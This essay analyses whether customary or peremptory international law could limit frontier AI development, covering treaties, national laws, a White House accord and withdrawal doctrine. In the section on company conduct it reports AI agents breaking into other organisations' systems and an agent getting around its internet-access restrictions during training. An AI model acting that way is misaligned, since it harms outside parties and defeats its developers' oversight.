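A party can leave the convention by giving notice at any time, without offering a reason. Its exit takes effect on the first day of the month after three months have passed, so a state that gave notice on 10 January would be out on 1 May. An amendment takes effect only once every party has accepted it, so strengthening the convention could take much longer than leaving it.

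The database listed 21 signatories in October 2026, not including China, and still only the European Union had ratified. The signatures count as state practice, but they are poor evidence for a limit on development, because the negotiators chose to leave out most unreleased research.

### United Nations resolutions and summit declarations

In March 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted without a vote its first general resolution on AI, proposed by the United States. In it, states call on one another to stop using AI systems that cannot comply with human rights law. This is the closest the resolution comes to a prohibition, and it concerns the use of AI and duties states already had. The resolution does not cover military AI. In July 2024, the Assembly also adopted without a vote a Chinese resolution on helping poorer countries develop AI capacity.

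In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments compare their approaches. The panel's reports must be "non-prescriptive", so the panel could describe the danger of very large training runs but not recommend a cap on them. When the Assembly voted on the panel's members in February 2026, 117 states voted in favour and two, including the United States, voted against.

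The panel's reports could still matter for the law later, as those of a similar scientific body did in the climate opinion. If the panel reported broad agreement that frontier models threatened many lives, a government would find it harder to argue that light regulation was careful enough.

The declarations from international AI summits are even weaker as law. In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, recognised that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They resolved to work together on the problem but did not promise to limit anything. China did not sign the ministerial statement at the next summit, in Seoul in 2024, and the United States and Britain refused to sign the statement from the Paris summit in 2025.

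The United States and China both endorsed the declaration from the New Delhi summit in February 2026, as did more than 80 other countries and organisations. But that declaration is voluntary and mostly about spreading the benefits of AI, so the Bletchley Declaration is still the best evidence that both leading states take catastrophic risk seriously. In endorsing it, they recognised the danger but did not accept a duty to prevent it.

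### Military AI

States have been more willing to talk about law when the subject is weapons. In votes and statements on military AI, most governments accept that the existing laws of war apply to weapons that use AI. This is *opinio juris*, since they are describing a legal duty, but the duty concerns how armed forces choose and attack targets. It applies regardless of how advanced the AI is, and it does not restrict companies from training frontier models.

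The newer commitments on military AI are not legally binding. Nearly 60 states have joined a declaration on responsible military use that the United States launched in 2023, but China has not. At a conference in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed a set of principles, and the United States and China did not. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 to hold more consultations on autonomous weapons, but the negotiators who met this November could agree only to keep talking.

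In November 2024, President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is the clearest limit on AI that the two leading states have endorsed together. They presented it as a shared policy, but it would be a good start for a narrow customary rule if both repeated it and described it as a legal duty. It would not restrict how anyone builds a model.

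### Laws on frontier developers

Domestic laws do create legal duties, and they count as state practice. The European Union's AI Act comes closest to regulating development itself. Since August 2025, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has been presumed to pose a "systemic risk". The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass that threshold. It must also test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

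The Act doesn't prohibit a training run of any size. The MIRI draft treaty would ban runs above 10²⁴ operations, whereas the Act requires notification and testing for a run ten times larger. A Union law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk uses of AI, such as recruitment, to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review. The duties for general-purpose models stayed in place.

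In the United States, most binding rules on AI come from the states, including California, New York and Illinois. Since January 2026, California has required large developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. They must normally report a critical safety incident within 15 days. New York's similar law takes effect in January 2027. The version its legislature first passed banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version dropped the ban.

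The federal government has moved in the opposite direction. In 2023 President Biden ordered companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in 2025. That December he directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. American practice is therefore divided, as Greek practice was on immunity, and a court would probably give California's law less weight than it would give a consistent national policy.

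China's main rules on generative AI date from 2023. A company that offers such a service to the public may have to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm, and it must keep prohibited content out of the answers. Rules on chatbots that imitate human companions took effect in July 2026. These rules are strict by American standards, but they mostly control what reaches the public. The 2023 rules do not cover a company that develops a model without offering it to the public in China, and the Council of Europe convention has roughly the same gap.

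None of these laws is good evidence of *opinio juris*. The European Union passed its Act mainly to create common rules for its internal market, and California passed its law to protect Californians. A legislature can make something compulsory at home without thinking that international law requires it, as most do with speed limits.

The European Union's declaration on the Council of Europe convention is a partial exception, because it presents the AI Act as how the Union will carry out an international duty. This is a rare link between a law on frontier models and international law. But the duty comes from a treaty, and obeying a treaty is weak evidence of customary international law.

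### The White House Accord

Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* names the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting with Trump but did not sign.

Under the one-page text, each company will monitor its models during training and deployment, especially for cyber, biological and chemical risks and for models that break into other systems. An internal team will check that the controls work, an outside auditor will assess them, and a board committee will oversee the arrangement. Because the controls apply during training, the accord on paper covers more of development than the Council of Europe convention does, but it doesn't limit what a company may build. It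 also sets no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so two companies could both comply while checking for different things.

The accord's wording is close to the opposite of *opinio juris*, the belief that a practice is legally required. The signatories promise the controls "regardless of whether this is required of companies", according to the text reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). They add that "it may make sense to codify these steps" in future, which implies that they see no legal duty now. Trump called the accord "morally binding".

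Trump's signature makes the accord evidence of American practice, but that practice is to encourage companies to supervise themselves. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that the scheme he ordered in June for the government to examine frontier models before release was also voluntary. His administration thus chose twice within four months not to impose a duty on developers.

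On 26 September, President Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He said the country was at least a year ahead of China and intended to stay ahead. A president's public statements count as state practice. Trump gave competition as the reason for going on and made no claim about the law, so his remarks aren't a legal argument that states are free to build whatever they like. They are still hard to reconcile with any belief that the United States has a duty to slow down.

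### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

Trump made those remarks just after a summit at which he and Xi had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), describes the purpose of the dialogue as "to exchange views on risks and benefits". Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) describes it in nearly the same words. The two governments have therefore committed at most to talking. The White House announced that both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but the Chinese account kept "artificial intelligence".

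The incident channel is more promising, though much depends on the details. If each government warned the other whenever an AI system got out of control, they would be repeating a recognisable act. Custom requires such repetition, and limits on compute don't easily provide it. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times, asked whether the text would define an "incident" and who would be at each end of the line. Without a definition, the two sides could disagree about when to use the channel.

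Before the two leaders met again in November, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. Such procedures could become custom. But best practices are recommendations, and Bessent did not suggest that either country had an obligation to the other to follow them.

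On 16 November, two days before the November meeting began, the United States tightened its restrictions on Chinese companies that use advanced American chips in data centres abroad, according to CNA's *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says*. Export controls like these are the most forceful limits on frontier development that any government has imposed. But they restrain a rival, and the United States justifies them by its own security, so they are not evidence that it believes everyone, itself included, has to hold back.

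### What followed the accord

The accord became slightly more concrete on 3 December, when administration officials met the companies. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the deadlines the White House announced. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce how it will monitor its models. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and by then the companies "will aim" to have had a board committee review their compliance.

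The dates make it possible to check whether a company has kept its promises. They also involve the government more, since it now helps set the timetable for the companies' controls. If a company missed a deadline and the White House did nothing, the accord would look like a statement of good intentions. If the White House threatened the company with regulation, the threat would count as American practice in favour of outside audits, but not as evidence that international law required them.

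Trump's new interagency group on AI, the Super Intelligence Force, is due to report on the risks around the start of February, 120 days after he announced it. Its advice could lead to binding rules, but he created it partly to keep the United States ahead.

Other governments have been similarly cautious. On 12 November Britain and Norway published a non-binding agreement, the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). According to Xinhua's *Norway, Britain agree to deepen AI cooperation* (2026), they plan to explore joint work on model testing and on international oversight of advanced AI. The two governments aim to follow the statement with a more detailed memorandum. Agreements like this help officials learn to test models together, as a future treaty would require, but neither government has accepted a duty to test anything.

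### What the companies have done

AI companies have sometimes restrained themselves more than any government has required. At the Seoul summit in 2024, 16 of them, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they had set. Anthropic already had a Responsible Scaling Policy, under which it would pause if its safety measures fell behind what its models could do.

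Anthropic rewrote that policy in February 2026 and dropped the pledge. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The change is hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise, but that promise was voluntary, so no government could enforce it. Anthropic's reason was the one that worries negotiators most, because a government that fears falling behind has the same motive to abandon a treaty.

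A few months later, companies did pause some of their work. In August OpenAI announced that it had stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks after its AI agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September an OpenAI agent got around restrictions on its internet access during training, and the company said it would pause all other training of its most capable models that involved tool use. It planned to resume once it was confident it had added enough safeguards.

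These pauses showed impressive restraint, because the companies lost time in a close race. They don't count as state practice, since the companies chose them, and they differed in length and scope. OpenAI also made clear that it would decide for itself when to resume.

Company practice can influence the law when a government adopts it, as California has done. The leading developers had published plans for managing catastrophic risks before they were required to, and the state then made such plans a legal duty. One weakness of the law is that a company may loosen its plan as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. In Europe, developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by following a code of practice, which also draws on what companies were already doing.

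Governments can also order companies to take steps that the companies have so far taken voluntarily. If the US government had told OpenAI to stop training in September, it would have been the first time it had halted a frontier model on safety grounds. Regulators could now point to the pauses to show that stopping is technically possible. A court deciding whether a government had been careful enough might ask why it had not required a step that its own companies had taken.

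The third way is through complaints by other states. OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents hacked into an Australian government data portal, among other sites. Suppose Australia complained that international law required the United States to control such agents, and the United States accepted this and promised to do better. That exchange would be better evidence of custom than any number of company pledges, because two governments would be treating the control of frontier AI as a legal duty. If the United States replied that the matter was between Australia and OpenAI, that would be evidence against such a duty.

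### The evidence side by side

The table shows the main items and what each contributes to a possible customary rule.

| Instrument | Date | Who | Binding? | Wording of the obligation | What it shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's rules on generative AI | August 2023 | China | Yes, on companies | Assess and register certain public services | Control over what reaches the public |
| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | 28 states and the EU | No | "Resolve to work together" | Shared concern about catastrophe |
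| First UN resolution on AI | March 2024 | UN members, without a vote | No | "Calls upon" states | Support for safe use of AI |
| Council of Europe convention | September 2024 | 21 signatories, one ratification | Not yet in force | "Shall adopt or maintain measures" | Willingness to accept duties on use, with most unreleased research left out |
| Biden–Xi statement on nuclear weapons | November 2024 | United States and China | No | Affirms the need for human control | A shared limit on one use of AI |
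| EU AI Act, rules on general-purpose models | August 2025 | European Union | Yes, on companies | Notify, test, reduce risks, report | The closest practice on development |
| California's frontier AI law | January 2026 | California | Yes, on companies | Publish a safety plan and follow it | Practice on transparency, in tension with federal policy |
| A Coruña principles on military AI | February 2026 | 35 states | No | Political endorsement | The leading AI states stayed out |
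| Anthropic's revised policy | February 2026 | One company | No | Earlier pledge to pause dropped | How easily a voluntary limit can go |
| Pauses in training | August and September 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic | No | The companies' own decisions | Restraint is possible, but no state required it |
| US–China dialogue | September 2026 | United States and China | No | "Exchange views" | Willingness to talk |
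| White House Accord | September 2026 | President Trump and six companies | No | "Regardless of whether this is required" | Official support for self-supervision |
| UK–Norway statement | November 2026 | Britain and Norway | No | Explore joint work | Interest in shared testing |

### Whether a norm is emerging

The case that a norm is emerging is strongest for a rule about procedure. European law requires developers of the largest models to test them and report serious incidents, California requires safety plans and incident reports, and China requires security assessments for some public services. The Trump administration, which dislikes regulation, has set up voluntary examination of models before release and endorsed outside audits. The United States and China have agreed to set up a channel for communicating about incidents, but they have not agreed to report them. Nearly all of this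 has happened since 2023, and it involves the states that do most of the frontier development.

Customary international law can also begin with acts that governments first regard as merely sensible. Coastal states, for example, started claiming the seabed before they had a settled legal theory for doing so. On this view, governments are now building up a practice of taking precautions with frontier AI, and they may come to see these as a legal duty once they begin to expect them from one another. It helps that the precautions are fairly undemanding, since a government can require testing without giving up its lead.

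This argument is reasonable as a prediction, but it overstates how uniform the practice is. A Chinese official may want to know whether a chatbot will criticise the Communist Party, while a European one wants to know whether a model could help someone make a weapon. Both call for an assessment, but a judge who compared the assessments might find little in common. The American examination is voluntary, so a developer that refused would break no federal rule. As with the lines that states once drew across their bays, it is clearer that states share the general idea than that they follow a common practice.

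The case that no norm exists is stronger for limits on development. No government has capped the compute that its own companies may use, and binding rules mostly do not apply to a model until its release. The European Union regulates earlier, but it still lets developers build models of any size. The lack of binding commitments is also deliberate. Governments know how to write a treaty, but when they discuss frontier AI they keep choosing words such as "voluntary" and "exchange views". A court would treat that wording as evidence that they did not mean to be bound.

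Many governments accept that their general duties, such as protecting the right to life, already apply to AI, and the 2024 UN resolution supports this. Defenders of the emerging norm could use this to argue that states must act carefully, but it doesn't show that states have agreed on what careful governments must do about a training run of 10²⁷ operations. The two states that matter most have said almost nothing about this in legal terms, and the United States has stated as a political position that it won't slow down.

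On the present evidence, there is no limit on frontier development under customary international law, and none seems close. A customary rule on testing and incident reports has more of a basis, but is at most at an early stage. The clearest sign of progress would be a government citing international law to protest another state's decision to let a company release an untested model.

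## Whether a leading AI state can stay outside a customary rule or leave it

If a customary limit on frontier AI ever forms, a state that objected early enough can stay outside it. Once the rule binds a state, international law has no procedure for leaving it, though states have sometimes got rid of an old rule by openly breaking it.

### How a state becomes a persistent objector

To stay outside a customary rule, a state must object while the rule is still forming, according to the International Law Commission. It must clearly tell other states that it doesn't accept the rule or doesn't intend to be bound by it, so an internal foreign ministry memo is not enough. It must keep objecting both before and after the rule forms. It doesn't have to respond to every resolution, but it must object again when silence would suggest that it had given in. If it drops the objection, even without saying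 so, the rule binds it. In a dispute, the state itself must show that it qualifies for the exemption. No state can exempt itself from a peremptory norm by objecting.

A state can object to a customary rule through statements alone, so a country that has never trained a large model can object to a ban on training them. Green concludes in *The Persistent Objector Rule in the Work of the International Law Commission*, from how states have reacted to one another's objections, that conduct without a statement is not enough. A government that licensed enormous training runs for ten years and never mentioned the law would not be exempt from the ban, although its conduct might help stop the rule from forming.

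In his study of the exemption, James Green treats persistence and consistency as separate requirements, so a state could object to a rule 20 times, support it once, and lose its exemption. He cites Turkey's position on landmines to show how damaging one contrary statement can be. The Commission's wording is a little more forgiving because it rules out only "significant contradictions", but Green notes that states have sometimes refused to overlook smaller ones.

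President Trump's remark in September 2026 that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" would not qualify as an objection to a customary rule, because an objection has to reject the rule as law.

### Two judgments from the 1950s

Lawyers usually trace the exemption to two cases the International Court of Justice could have decided without it. In *Asylum* (1950), the Court rejected the Latin American custom that Colombia relied on to shelter a Peruvian politician. It added that the custom would not have bound Peru anyway, because Peru had stayed out of the conventions that supported it.

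A year later, in *Fisheries*, the Court rejected the ten-mile limit on lines across bays, which Britain had tried to enforce against Norway. It again gave a second reason, that the limit would not have bound Norway anyway because Norway had always opposed any attempt to apply it to its coast.

*Withdrawing from International Custom* (Bradley and Gulati, 2010) points out that these remarks settle little. Peru had not repeatedly objected to anything, and the alleged custom was regional. Neither passage clearly requires a state to object before the rule has formed. Norway had argued for something closer to a general right to refuse.

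Legal writers developed the exception for objecting states after the *Fisheries* judgment. Gerald Fitzmaurice, the legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, wrote in 1953 that the judgment allowed a state to opt out of a rule only before the rule had become established. Ian Brownlie, a British lawyer, seems to have coined the term "persistent objector" in a 1966 textbook.

In the 1970s, Michael Akehurst, another British scholar, gave the best practical reason for exempting dissenting states from a new rule. If one state's dissent could block a rule for everyone, hardly any new rules would form. If a rule bound the dissenters too, states would be making law by majority vote without having agreed how large the majority must be or whether every vote counts equally. The exemption avoids both problems.

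### How much states use the exemption

Scholars disagree about how often governments have relied on persistent objection. Ted Stein reported in 1985 that he could find no examples outside the two cases. Maurice Mendelson claimed in 1998 that there was "quite a wealth" of practice for anyone who looked hard enough, but Anthony D'Amato wrote in 2014 that no state had ever invoked persistent objection.

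Green takes a middle position, finding enough examples to show that the exemption exists, and more of them in this century, but still not many. They include Britain's objections to the ban on reprisals against civilians in war and American objections to a ban on using herbicides as a weapon. A substantial minority of the Commission's members doubted the exemption or its place in the conclusions. No government that commented objected to including it, and Switzerland expressly accepted it but said it had never used it.

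Green's middle position looks the most convincing, because a few clear examples are enough to disprove a claim of "never". But the exemption may still be hard to use. Bradley and Gulati cite the scholar Michael Byers, who thinks political pressure explains why even the United States, Japan and Britain have eventually backed away from objections. Nobody has tested the exemption on a rule meant to prevent a global catastrophe, where the pressure on a lone objector would presumably be greater.

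### Three states and one ban

Suppose that in 2028 most governments with large data centres, including the United States and China, start refusing to license training runs above 10²⁷ operations. They say international law is coming to require this, and by 2036 the ban has become customary law. Brazil, Japan and Canada respond differently.

| Year | Brazil | Japan | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | Tells the UN General Assembly that it does not accept the ban as law | Says nothing | Objects in the same terms as Brazil |
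| 2031 | Repeats its objection | Says nothing | Repeats its objection |
| 2033 | Refuses to sign a declaration that such runs are unlawful, and explains why | Says nothing | Signs the declaration |
| 2036 | The ban becomes custom | The ban becomes custom | The ban becomes custom |
| 2037 | Repeats its objection | Objects for the first time | Objects again |
| 2038 | May license a run of 10²⁸ operations | May not | May not |

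Brazil is not bound by the rule because it objected in time, told other states and maintained its objection. Japan objected a year too late. Its silence before 2036 counted as acceptance, and its later objection could not release it from the rule. Canada objected in time but then signed a text that called the runs unlawful, which ended its exemption before the rule had formed. Its statement in 2037 came too late to start a new exemption.

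In a real dispute, nobody would have announced that the ban became law in 2036. Japan would argue that the practice was still unsettled in 2037 and that its objection was therefore on time, but it would have to prove this. Canada would say that the declaration was only political. That defence would be stronger if the text had called the ban a goal instead of law. Canada could probably have protected itself by signing with a written statement that its legal position had not changed.

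Brazil might also lose its exemption if it joined sanctions against another country for breaking the ban in 2045, because it would then be treating the ban as law.

A poorer country could be bound by a rule it had no reason to think about. A committee of the International Law Association, an organisation of lawyers, concluded in 2000 that a state cannot claim the exemption if it takes up the activity only after the rule is established. A country that has no advanced chips in 2028 and can first afford a large data centre in 2045 might therefore be bound by a ban it never discussed.

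The American scholar Andrew Guzman would let a state object when a customary rule first affects it significantly. That seems fairer, but for AI it would let each country opt out just as it became able to build something dangerous. Under present law, a cautious government could object now, with almost nothing to lose, in case it later wants to stay outside the rule. If many governments did this, the rule might never form.

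### If the objectors are the countries that build frontier AI

The persistent objector exemption applies only if a customary rule forms. The Commission distinguishes this from the case where so many states object that there is no general practice, and so no state is bound. For frontier AI, objections from the United States and China alone might be enough to prevent a rule from forming, because both are specially affected states. The exemption is therefore mainly useful to a country such as Brazil in the example, which could build a frontier model but could not block the rule by objecting.

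The case of a single leading objector is harder. Suppose China, the European Union's members and most other states adopted the ban while the United States opposed it. A court might find that no customary rule had formed, because state practice was not representative without the country that does the most frontier development. Or it might find that the ban had become customary law but that the United States was exempt. Either way, the United States could lawfully go on training.

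According to the Commission, states that opposed a 12-mile territorial sea hoped to keep a narrower limit for everyone and, if that failed, to prevent other states from enforcing the wider one against them. Most eventually gave up, including the United States, which moved from three miles to 12 in 1988. Holding out had left them with narrower territorial seas than their neighbours claimed. But a country that held out alone against an AI ban would have no competitors in the banned technology, so it would have much less reason to give in.

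### The argument for a right to leave

Bradley and Gulati think Japan's position in the example is unfair. Under the present law, which they call the Mandatory View, a state bound by a customary rule cannot withdraw by itself, however much notice it gives. They propose a Default View, under which a state could withdraw from at least some customary rules by publicly announcing its withdrawal. The state would still be responsible for anything it had done before withdrawing, and it might have to wait out a notice period.

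Their historical research shows that this is an old idea. Emmerich de Vattel, a Swiss jurist whose 1758 treatise American judges often used, wrote that a nation could drop a custom it found disadvantageous if it said so before any dispute arose. The US Supreme Court reasoned similarly in 1812, in a case about a French warship that its former American owners wanted back. The Court held that the ship was immune, partly because the United States had given no notice that it would stop following the usual custom.

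Scholars had begun to reject the right to leave a customary rule by 1905, when Lassa Oppenheim wrote in a leading textbook that no state could declare itself free of a recognised rule. He cited no authority for this. Bradley and Gulati find it plausible that Western lawyers wanted to stop newly admitted countries in Asia and elsewhere from rejecting rules that a few Western powers had made. They admit that the court decisions they cite are all American, so the older view may have been less common elsewhere. Vattel also held that states could not leave some rules, including those that protected nations' security, and an AI ban might have been one of them.

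Their case for reviving the right depends more on how custom works today:

- Nobody can say exactly when or how a customary rule forms, yet it is very hard to change afterwards. Constitutions are hard to change too, but people usually draft and debate them carefully first.
- A state stuck with a bad rule has to break it, or persuade other states to change it. Some of them may hold out for concessions.
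- Governments may fight a promising new rule because they could never get out of it. A right to leave would work as insurance.
- If a treaty's rules become custom, the exit clause in the treaty loses much of its value.

The last argument matters most for durable AI limits. Bradley and Gulati see it as a defect that a state could leave a treaty and remain bound by the same rule as custom. Anyone who wants limits to outlast a government would want custom for that very reason. But they are right that binding states this way has a drawback. A president might refuse to join an AI treaty with a generous exit clause for fear that its limits would later become custom and the country could not withdraw from them.

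### What the critics say

Two replies appeared in the *Yale Law Journal*'s online forum within months. One of them, *Treaty Denunciation and "Withdrawal" from Customary International Law* (2011), disputes the comparison with treaties. A state that uses a treaty's exit clause is exercising a right that all parties agreed to and share. Without such an agreement, the Vienna Convention allows exit only on narrow grounds. States that follow a custom usually haven't agreed on exit terms, and they follow it because they regard it as binding. Applied consistently, the comparison would let a state leave a custom only if the others had agreed that it could.

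This objection is largely right about the law. Bradley and Gulati partly answer it by suggesting that a customary rule could take its exit terms, such as a notice period, from a treaty on the same subject. A state leaving a customary AI ban might then have to give the 12 months' notice in the MIRI draft. It is much less clear that the duty to dismantle data centres could also carry over, and without that duty the notice would give other states little protection.

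The same reply argues that Bradley and Gulati focus too much on what a state gives up and too little on what it gets. Each state's right to leave makes every other state's commitment less reliable. Small countries would lose most, because law is one of their few defenses against the United States, which can defend itself with armies and money.

One defence of the Mandatory View is that by the time a state wants to leave a rule, other states have come to depend on it. Bradley and Gulati call this argument circular, since states would rely less on a rule if they knew that others could leave it. They also think that advance notice is often enough, and give the example of a ban on searching diplomats' sealed bags. If a country announced that it would start to X-ray the bags, others could change what they sent and X-ray its bags in return.

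*Withdrawing from International Custom: Terrible Food, Small Portions* (2011), the second reply, describes compliance as an investment. A state gives up something now because it expects others to keep giving up the same thing for years. If they can leave whenever they like, the investment is worth less and fewer states will make it. It adds that some rules are useful only if nearly everyone obeys them. If a few countries withdrew from a limit on catching an endangered fish, the fish could die out despite everyone else's restraint.

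### Which view suits frontier AI

A ban on superintelligence is much more like the fishing limit than the X-ray rule. If one country withdrew and built an AI system it could not control, its giving notice would not protect its neighbours. A country that had held its companies back for ten years also could not recover that time in a 12-month notice period.

Bradley and Gulati accept that cooperation may sometimes depend on restricting withdrawal from a customary rule. They imagine a rule that every state must destroy its biological weapons. One state could wait until the others had done so, then withdraw and keep its own. Because the others can foresee this, nobody disarms. Bradley and Gulati would also consider ending the persistent objector's exemption from rules against serious cross-border harm. On their theory, then, a customary AI ban might bind Brazil as well as Japan in the earlier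 example.

Their better objection is that custom would probably fail to control such a danger. They note that states have turned to treaties and the Security Council for problems such as climate change and the financing of terrorism, because custom provides no inspectors and lets states benefit from other states' restraint without restraining themselves. Custom has the same weaknesses when applied to AI.

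The strongest reason to let states leave a customary rule is that it may become outdated. If researchers learned to make very large models safe, a customary ban on them could last for years after it stopped being useful, and no review conference would have the power to lift it. But when a rule is bad for everyone, it makes more sense to change it for all states. Letting one government leave on its own judgement would also allow a government that was wrong about the danger to leave.

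A right to leave would do less harm if the rule only required governments to warn each other about AI incidents. If the United States stopped warning China, China could stop warning the United States, and each could still exchange warnings with other countries. Both countries would be less safe, but the loss would be fairly easy to see and reverse.

### How states change a custom

States can derogate from a customary rule by treaty, which means agreeing not to apply it between themselves. This works well when a state can treat each country differently, as it can with fishing rights, but badly for a limit on training runs, because a run that exceeds the limit does so with respect to every country. If the United States and China signed a treaty that let each other exceed a customary limit, neither could complain about the other's runs, but both would still owe a state that hadn't signed, such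 as Barbados, the duty to respect the limit.

A state that wants to change a customary rule for everyone, without a new treaty that all states join, usually has to act against the rule and hope that others accept the change. On 28 September 1945, President Harry Truman proclaimed that the United States regarded the natural resources of the continental shelf off its coasts as subject to its jurisdiction and control. The shelf, the shallow seabed next to a coast, can extend far beyond the territorial sea. Truman claimed a right that no general rule yet gave, though it is debatable whether he broke a rule, because lawyers disagreed about who, if anyone, owned the seabed beyond the territorial sea.

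Other governments mostly made claims of their own instead of protesting. States wrote the right into a convention in 1958, and in 1969 the International Court of Justice observed that lawyers had soon come to regard the proclamation as the starting point of the law on the subject.

Truman left ships free to sail above the shelf, which helped his claim. In 1947 Chile and Peru went further and claimed the sea itself out to 200 nautical miles. The United States and Britain protested. It took until 1982 for states to adopt a convention that gave coastal countries control of the resources in a zone that wide.

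The law on suing foreign governments changed in a similar way. Most courts once refused to hear almost all claims against foreign states. From the late nineteenth century some countries began to allow claims over commercial dealings, and the United States formally joined them in 1952. Bradley and Gulati note that other states did not generally accuse the first movers of breaking the law, and take this as a sign that the Mandatory View never fully described what states do. A defender of that view could answer that the change became lawful because enough states accepted it, which is how custom is supposed to develop.

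It may take fewer states to end a rule than to create one. *Terrible Food, Small Portions* illustrates this by supposing that a customary rule needs the support of 80 per cent of states, or 155 of the UN's 193 members. If 95 per cent support the rule, or about 183 states, it ends once 29 of them turn against it. The real law has no such percentage and does not count every state equally, so a customary AI limit might collapse if just the United States and China rejected it.

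Suppose that in 2040 the United States announced that the ban on training runs above 10²⁷ operations was no longer law, and licensed a run ten times larger. If 120 governments protested and China did not license a similar run, the ban would survive and the United States would be in breach. If China, Britain and France licensed similar runs within the year and few other states complained, the ban would cease to be law. States able to copy the breach would have a strong reason to do so, because they would fear falling behind, while the others could only protest.

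### Breaches that confirm the rule

A breach can strengthen a customary rule. In *Nicaragua* (1986), the International Court of Justice considered whether states had acquired a new right to support rebels in other countries, since many governments had done so. It held that states' conduct doesn't have to match a rule perfectly for the rule to exist, and that courts should generally treat departures as breaches, not as signs of a new rule. The court also held that a government confirms a rule when it defends its conduct by claiming an exception, even if the defence fails.

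The United States had justified its support for the Nicaraguan rebels as collective self-defence, arguing that Nicaragua was attacking its neighbours. It had not claimed a general legal right to help rebels it favoured, so its conduct was not evidence that such a right existed.

Denying a breach has much the same effect as excusing it. If a government hid a training run of 10²⁸ operations and, once caught, insisted that the run had stopped just below 10²⁷, it would be admitting that the limit mattered. Excuses presumably stop supporting the rule at some point. If every country with frontier developers exceeded the limit each year and called each run an exception, it would be hard to find any general practice of obeying it.

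A government that wants to race while its rival holds back therefore has a reason to excuse its own conduct rather than reject the ban. If the United States declared that the ban no longer applied and other states agreed, China would be free of it too. The United States could instead call its training run a permitted safety experiment. Other states might reject that claim, but the ban would still bind China.

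## Whether a peremptory norm on AI could arise, and how it could be changed

The United States and China could probably end an ordinary customary limit on frontier AI by rejecting it together. A peremptory norm would be harder to escape, because any treaty they made to set it aside would be void. But no peremptory norm on AI exists, and creating one would be very difficult. If states did create one, it might be hard to correct later.

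### How a norm becomes peremptory

Under Article 53 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty is void if it conflicts with a peremptory norm at the time states conclude it. Under Article 64, if a new peremptory norm emerges later, any existing treaty that conflicts with it becomes void and terminates.

Article 53 defines a peremptory norm by what states as a whole accept, but gives no method for determining what they accept. The International Law Commission's conclusions, *Peremptory norms of general international law (jus cogens)* (2022), set a two-step test. The norm must already belong to general international law, usually as custom. States as a whole must then accept it as peremptory. A government can therefore agree that a rule is binding custom while denying that it is peremptory.

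The second step requires acceptance by "a very large and representative majority of States", but not all. The majority must include States from different regions, legal systems and cultures. Evidence of acceptance can come from official statements, laws, court judgments, treaties and UN resolutions. The views of companies and campaigners can provide context but don't count as acceptance, so even a letter signed by every leading AI researcher would not count towards making a ban on superintelligence peremptory.

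The annex to the conclusions lists eight norms:

- the prohibition of aggression
- the prohibition of genocide
- the prohibition of crimes against humanity
- the basic rules of international humanitarian law, which governs the conduct of war
- the prohibition of racial discrimination and apartheid
- the prohibition of slavery
- the prohibition of torture
- the right of self-determination

The Commission took its list of eight norms from its own earlier work, and several governments objected to it. Japan thought such a list needed more care and evidence, according to the United Nations' *Summary record of the 25th meeting* (2022). Armenia objected to the test for identifying peremptory norms. Its delegate argued that the eight norms would have failed the test when they first emerged, because they came from moral law and courts recognised them before states did. The United Nations' *Sixth Committee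 Speakers Tackle Identification, Application of Peremptory Norms-Jus Cogens Concept* reports this exchange, which took place in the General Assembly's legal committee in October 2022. If Armenia is right about the history, a court could one day declare a peremptory norm on AI before most governments had thought about it.

### What peremptory status would add

If a ban on building superintelligence that nobody can control became peremptory, any country could hold a violator responsible, even a country that had suffered no special harm.

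A government would also lose the excuses that international law normally accepts, such as necessity or a countermeasure against another state's breach. The Commission says that none of them can justify breaking a peremptory norm. The United States therefore couldn't defend building an uncontrolled system by arguing that China was about to build one first, or even that China already had. This is an advantage over a treaty, where one serious violation of a compute cap could lawfully release every other party.

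If the breach was gross or systematic, all states would have to cooperate to end it, and none could help the violator maintain the result. The Netherlands, for example, would have to stop supplying chip-making machines to the project. But the Commission requires states to act "through lawful means", so the ban would not legalise bombing a data centre.

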